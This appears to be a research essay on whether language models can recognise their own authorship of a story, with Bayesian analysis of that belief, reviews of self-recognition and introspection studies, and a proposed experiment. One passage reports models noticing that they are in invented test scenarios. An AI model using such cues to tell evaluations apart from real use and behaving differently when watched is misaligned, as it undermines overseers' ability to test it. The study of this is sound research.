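If software samples the next word at temperature 1, each word appears with probability p(w). The expected belief after that word is therefore

E[b′] = Σ p(w) × b p_M(w) / p(w) = b Σ p_M(w) = b

The belief is a martingale. It can rise or fall in any one story, but its average over many stories stays at its starting value.

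For example, suppose the model initially assigns a 2% probability (an invented figure) to a machine being the author, and that machines choose the most predictable word more often than people do.

| Next word | Probability if a machine writes | Probability if a person writes | Model's prediction | Belief in a machine afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual word | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.704 | 2.56% |
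| Any other word | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.296 | 0.68% |

The usual word raises the belief slightly, and any other word lowers it a lot. The resulting beliefs average 2% when weighted by how often each occurs.

The average also limits the share of stories in which the belief ever gets high. Let q be the share in which it reaches 90% at some point, and suppose the software stops each of those stories at that moment. They contribute at least 0.9q to the average belief, which is still 2%. So 0.9q can't exceed 0.02, and q can't exceed about 2.2%, however long the stories are.

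All these stories are machine-written, but in nearly all of them the model never becomes confident of that. Its reasoning is still correct, because an ideal predictor generates stories with the same distribution as the documents it learned from, and so it treats its own text as another document from that collection. If a character suspects a machine author in one of every 1,000 human-written mysteries with a given opening, a character will also do so in about one of every 1,000 generated ones.

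A starting belief of 2% may be too low for a recent base model, since the web now contains a lot of machine-written text. If the belief started at 30%, it could reach 90% in up to a third of stories. These figures are for the belief that some machine wrote the text. The belief that the network predicting the story wrote it should start much lower, because most of the network's pre-training documents existed before it did, and it wrote almost none of them. If that belief started at one in a million, it would reach 90% in at most one story in 900,000.

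### Do real models keep to the limit?

The limit is a theoretical result about a belief that follows Bayes' rule, and a real model may not have such a belief. If researchers stop a story and ask the model who wrote it, or read an answer from its activations, the model's measured confidence that it wrote the story could drift upwards even when the software samples at temperature 1.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related question, whether a model's predictions change as it generates its own data. They gave models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of random outcomes, like flips of a biased coin, and had them continue it. A model's invented flips contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions. After 50 real flips, most models roughly met this standard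 over 25 invented flips, but they deviated more often over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, nearly all the models deviated even in short continuations.

The researchers suggest that small errors may accumulate. If a model has a probability p of departing from coherent reasoning at each step, it has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)^m of doing so at least once in m steps. With a 0.1% chance per step, that is 63% over a story of 1,000 steps.

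Drift can also stop. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five answers drawn separately from the model reduced the shift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the model's predictions to form a martingale.

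*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' beliefs in strategic games followed Bayes' rule less closely as the interaction went on. In early rounds, the beliefs that researchers read from the activations followed it more closely than the beliefs the models stated. A character's words might likewise be a poor guide to what the network has inferred.

None of these studies measured beliefs about authorship. Researchers could adapt a test from *Martingale Score* (2025), which fits a line relating each change in belief to the belief beforehand. The slope is zero for a coherent reasoner, because the current belief alone doesn't predict which way the next change will go. Researchers could measure a model's belief that a machine wrote the text at successive points in its own stories, then apply this test and check whether the average belief rises.

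### What breaks the limit

The derivation assumes that the words in the story appear as often as the model predicts. If they appear with some other probabilities s(w), the expected belief becomes

E[b′] = b Σ s(w) p_M(w) / p(w)

which may be higher or lower than b. This can happen in several ways.

**Low temperature.** At temperature 0.5, the usual word in the example appears 85% of the time instead of 70%, and the expected belief rises from 2% to 2.27% after one word. If the software always picks the usual word, the belief passes 90% after 25 words. This assumes that the model associates predictable text with machines, as GPT-3 seems to have done with loops. G. and Lindsey found that a base model's predictions grew more certain as it read its own low-temperature text, but they didn't test whether the model attributed the text to a machine.

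A post-trained model is no longer optimized to match the documents it learned from. Astral Codex Ten describes a post-trained version of GPT-3 that almost always answered 63 to one prompt for a random number, while an older version gave varied answers at the same temperature. Post-training also teaches a model that it is an AI, so it may assign a high probability to machine authorship from the first word.

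A model may find it easier to notice a contradiction when rereading its text than to avoid writing it. Suppose machines contradict themselves on one page in 100 and people on one page in 1,000. Each contradiction then multiplies the odds of a machine author by ten. Ignoring the pages without errors, three contradictions would raise the probability of a machine author from 2% to 17%, then 67%, then 95%. An ideal predictor would contradict itself only as often as the writers it learned from, so it would rarely produce three contradictions.

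If a person writes the opening and the model samples everything else, the limit still holds from the end of the opening. The limit can fail if the person keeps adding passages, because those words don't come from the model's predictions. The network can also compare the two styles. A person who only chooses among continuations has a similar effect. For example, if 2.2% of stories reach a belief of 90%, someone who generates 50 stories has about a two in three chance of finding at least one that does.

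If one of these conditions raises the belief, the reason may have little to do with self-recognition. Contradictions would suggest a careless machine, whichever model made them. Low temperature could make text from many models look machine-written. To get from "a machine wrote this" to "the model producing me wrote this", the network needs either evidence specific to its own text or separate knowledge that it is the one writing.

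### A predictor that learns from its own words

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain in *Shaking the foundations* what goes wrong when a predictor treats its own output as evidence about the world. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert learns, correctly, that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize.

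The model then has to choose a box with no information about where the prize is. It picks each box half the time, as the expert did on average. But once it has picked box 1, it infers from the records that the prize must be there, so it puts its chance of winning at 100% when the real chance is still 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The remedy is to treat the choice as an intervention, which they write as do(a). If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, then

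P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

An expert's choice of box is evidence about where the prize is because the expert knew its location. The model should not update its belief about the prize based on its own choice, but it can still learn from what it finds in the box.

The error can persist even when the model gets feedback. In another example, a model imitated an expert choosing among five slot machines, of which machine 1 paid out most often. In one run, the model never tried machine 1 and chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. It treated each of its own choices as evidence that an expert preferred machine 3. When Ortega and colleagues treated the choices as interventions, the model mostly chose machine 1 by the end of all three runs.

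A base model writing fiction is in a similar position. Suppose it happens to write that the butler's hands are shaking. A human author would probably have had a reason for that detail, so the network's next predictions make the butler more likely to be hiding something, even though nobody had decided that he was. This helps the fiction by turning accidental details into a plot, but it makes a machine author harder to detect, because the network takes each human-sounding sentence it generates as further evidence of a human author. The cell phone in the Victorian setting has the same effect when the network explains it as a deliberate choice.

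The remedy requires information about which words the network wrote. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word the model produces and the same word from someone else as different symbols. They compare this with a mechanism in the brain that sends a copy of each movement command to the sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. The plain text a base model reads doesn't mark this difference. Role markers in a chat partly do, but the model must still be trained to use them. A network that fully used this information would not need to identify its own words by their style.

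The delusion matters less when other evidence already makes the author's intent clear. If a detailed human-written outline names the murderer, for example, the butler's shaking hands would add little evidence about who did it.

### A detective in a long story

Suppose a model has written 20,000 words about an inspector investigating a death in a country house. The housekeeper's eyes were gray in one chapter and brown in another. Letters from three suspects all contain the phrase "a silence that had weight". The model now generates the inspector's next line.

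If a base model is writing, the text has no role markers, and the model predicts how a novel with these features would continue. It may well detect the shared phrase. In an informal test by janus, the base version of GPT-4 gave a commenter's name about 1,098 times more probability (a difference of 7.0 nats) after that person's own comment than after someone else's comment on the same post. The name still wasn't the model's top prediction, and a weaker base model did much worse. So a strong base model can infer something about who wrote a text, at least when its training data contain other writing by that author.

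In a detective story, though, the obvious conclusion is that one person forged all three letters. The inspector would be right that the letters have a single author, but he would accuse the secretary rather than the language model. The change in eye color might become a clue about twins. For the inspector to suspect a machine, the network would have to predict that this novel breaks the conventions of its genre. At temperature 1, an ideal base model would have him suspect one only as often as inspectors do in similar books.

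An assistant model would write the story in response to a user's request, so the whole story would be in the assistant's turn. The same role marker would label both the narrator's description of the manor and the inspector's speech as the assistant's. The network would therefore have strong evidence from the first word that it is writing both, but to write the story competently, it must portray the inspector as unaware of this.

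A user could get the inspector to admit that he is a language model by asking him. Lu and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B play various roles and then asked whether it was a large language model. In one reply, it said it was both a language model and an engineer. After they steered its activations away from the Assistant, it answered no. An inspector who admitted to being a language model would be right about his origins. But he might only be repeating what the Assistant had learned in training, and he could give the same answer in a manor written by a person.

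Šekrst studied models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that the chat format influenced how they described themselves more than any rewording of the question did. A post-trained OLMo 2 was able to write as an AI, but when asked to write its own diary, it described an ordinary human day. When asked to write as a fictional AI, it included AI-related content in 12 of 25 diary entries. Larger assistant models may behave differently.

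If the user supplies the narration and the model writes only the inspector's lines, role markers separate the inspector from his surroundings and attribute the surroundings to the user. If the user copied the narration from an earlier conversation with the same model, the markers would hide its real author, and the model would have to recognize it by style and content. This case comes closest to a character detecting that its own model wrote its world. The inspector's voice might interfere with that recognition, as G. found that one model's authorship claims depended heavily on its persona. G.'s personas included a noir detective and Sherlock, but they judged news summaries when asked, rather than commenting unprompted within a story.

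### The case for detection and the case against

Most of what detection requires already exists in some form. A long story contains far more evidence of its author than the short summaries and answers used in many recognition tests. Small models' activations separate their own summaries from human ones almost perfectly, even without the original prompt, so a network can contain information that its answers don't reveal. The role mark affects a model's behavior in a game that never mentions authorship. Some models also comment unprompted on artificial surroundings. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus found a sentence about pizza toppings among hundreds of pages of essays and remarked that someone might have put it there as a joke or a test. Nadeau's *AI pulls back the curtain* describes later models that noticed they were in invented test scenarios, including scenarios that can't have been in their training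 data. A detective is a natural character to voice such suspicions because his role is to notice what doesn't fit and explain it.

The evidence against this is about as strong. Base models showed no special reaction to their own text in G. and Lindsey's tests, and familiarity could explain the reaction of post-trained models. Wang and colleagues found that models often went back to their usual answer without reporting that someone had inserted text. Those models were speaking as themselves, with no story to maintain, so a character would probably be even less likely to mention it. Most of the test scenarios Nadeau describes were so implausible that a person would have noticed too. The forum post *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* gives another reason to doubt that wording was the main cue. It describes models trained to write user prompts that were hard to distinguish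 from real ones, but giving one of these models to an automated auditor didn't make its tests more realistic. The science fiction that models learned from is also an obvious source for characters who suspect a simulation.

The final conclusion, that the model producing the character also wrote its surroundings, has the least support. A detective might recognize Claude's style because Claude knows it from its training data, but another company's model could recognize it too. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard for self-knowledge, which is that a model should report facts about itself that another model can't, even after the other model trains on examples of the first one's behavior. On simple questions, such as whether its answer would be an even number, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted itself 17 percentage points better than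 GPT-4o did after such training. But models struggled with questions about long outputs, such as stories, and a character's surroundings are a long output too. The training also didn't help the models with related tests of self-awareness.

Both cases rest mainly on models that were behind the leading ones of late 2026.

### An experiment with swapped surroundings

A direct test would change who wrote the detective's surroundings while keeping the story the same. Two models of similar ability, A and B, would each write the narration, letters and other characters' dialogue for a set of mysteries, following the same scene-by-scene outlines. Human writers would do the same for comparison. Editors would match the versions for length, quality and number of contradictions. The detective's earlier lines would be identical in every version, so they couldn't reveal who wrote the rest.

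Each model would then write the detective's next lines at temperature 1. The prompts would not mention AI, simulation or authorship. In the main version, the surroundings would be in the user's turn, so that the role marker wouldn't suggest that the model had written them. A second version would put everything in the assistant's turn, as in an ordinary story.

Graders who didn't know who had written the surroundings would look for remarks that the world is artificial. They would separately count expressions of a vague sense of unreality, claims that a machine wrote the world, and claims that the speaker's own model wrote it. They would also record what evidence the detective gave, to distinguish remarks that point to something in the text, such as a repeated phrase, from those that don't, such as a sudden quotation from *The Matrix*.

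Let r(A, B) be the share of stories in which model A's detective makes such a remark when model B wrote the surroundings. The main result would be

D = [r(A, A) − r(A, B)] + [r(B, B) − r(B, A)]

Suppose each model's detective makes a remark in 2% of stories with surroundings written by its own model and 1% of stories with surroundings written by the other. D, the sum of the two models' differences, is then 2 percentage points. D would be zero if A's detectives were simply more suspicious, or if both models' detectives found B's prose equally odd.

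With those rates, the experiment would need about 1,200 independent stories in each of the four conditions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If remarks were ten times rarer, it would need about 12,000 in each. Open models allow a more sensitive measure, because researchers can read the probability of a fixed line without waiting for the model to produce it. They could compare the probability of "Someone is writing all of this" with that of an equally strange line unrelated to authorship, such as "Someone has drugged the tea."

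D could also be negative. Another model's prose is usually more surprising, so a detective might find his world stranger when a different model wrote it. That would show that authorship affected what the detective said, but not that he had recognized his own model's work.

Several controls would help interpret a positive result:

- **A second sample from the same model.** Replacing A's narration with another version by A would show whether swapping passages causes remarks by itself.
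- **Equal surprise.** Choosing passages that surprise the reading model equally, relative to what it expected, would reduce the role of familiarity.
- **A trained outsider.** Model B could train on labeled examples of A's writing. If B's detective then identified A's surroundings as well as A's detective did, the result would give no evidence of private self-knowledge.
- **Internal edits.** Researchers could remove a signal related to authorship while the model reads the surroundings. If the remarks became rarer but the detective still solved the case, the signal probably helped cause them.
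- **A base model.** An ideal base model's detectives would make such remarks as often as detectives in comparable human-written books. A higher rate at temperature 1 would show a departure from that ideal, though not its cause.
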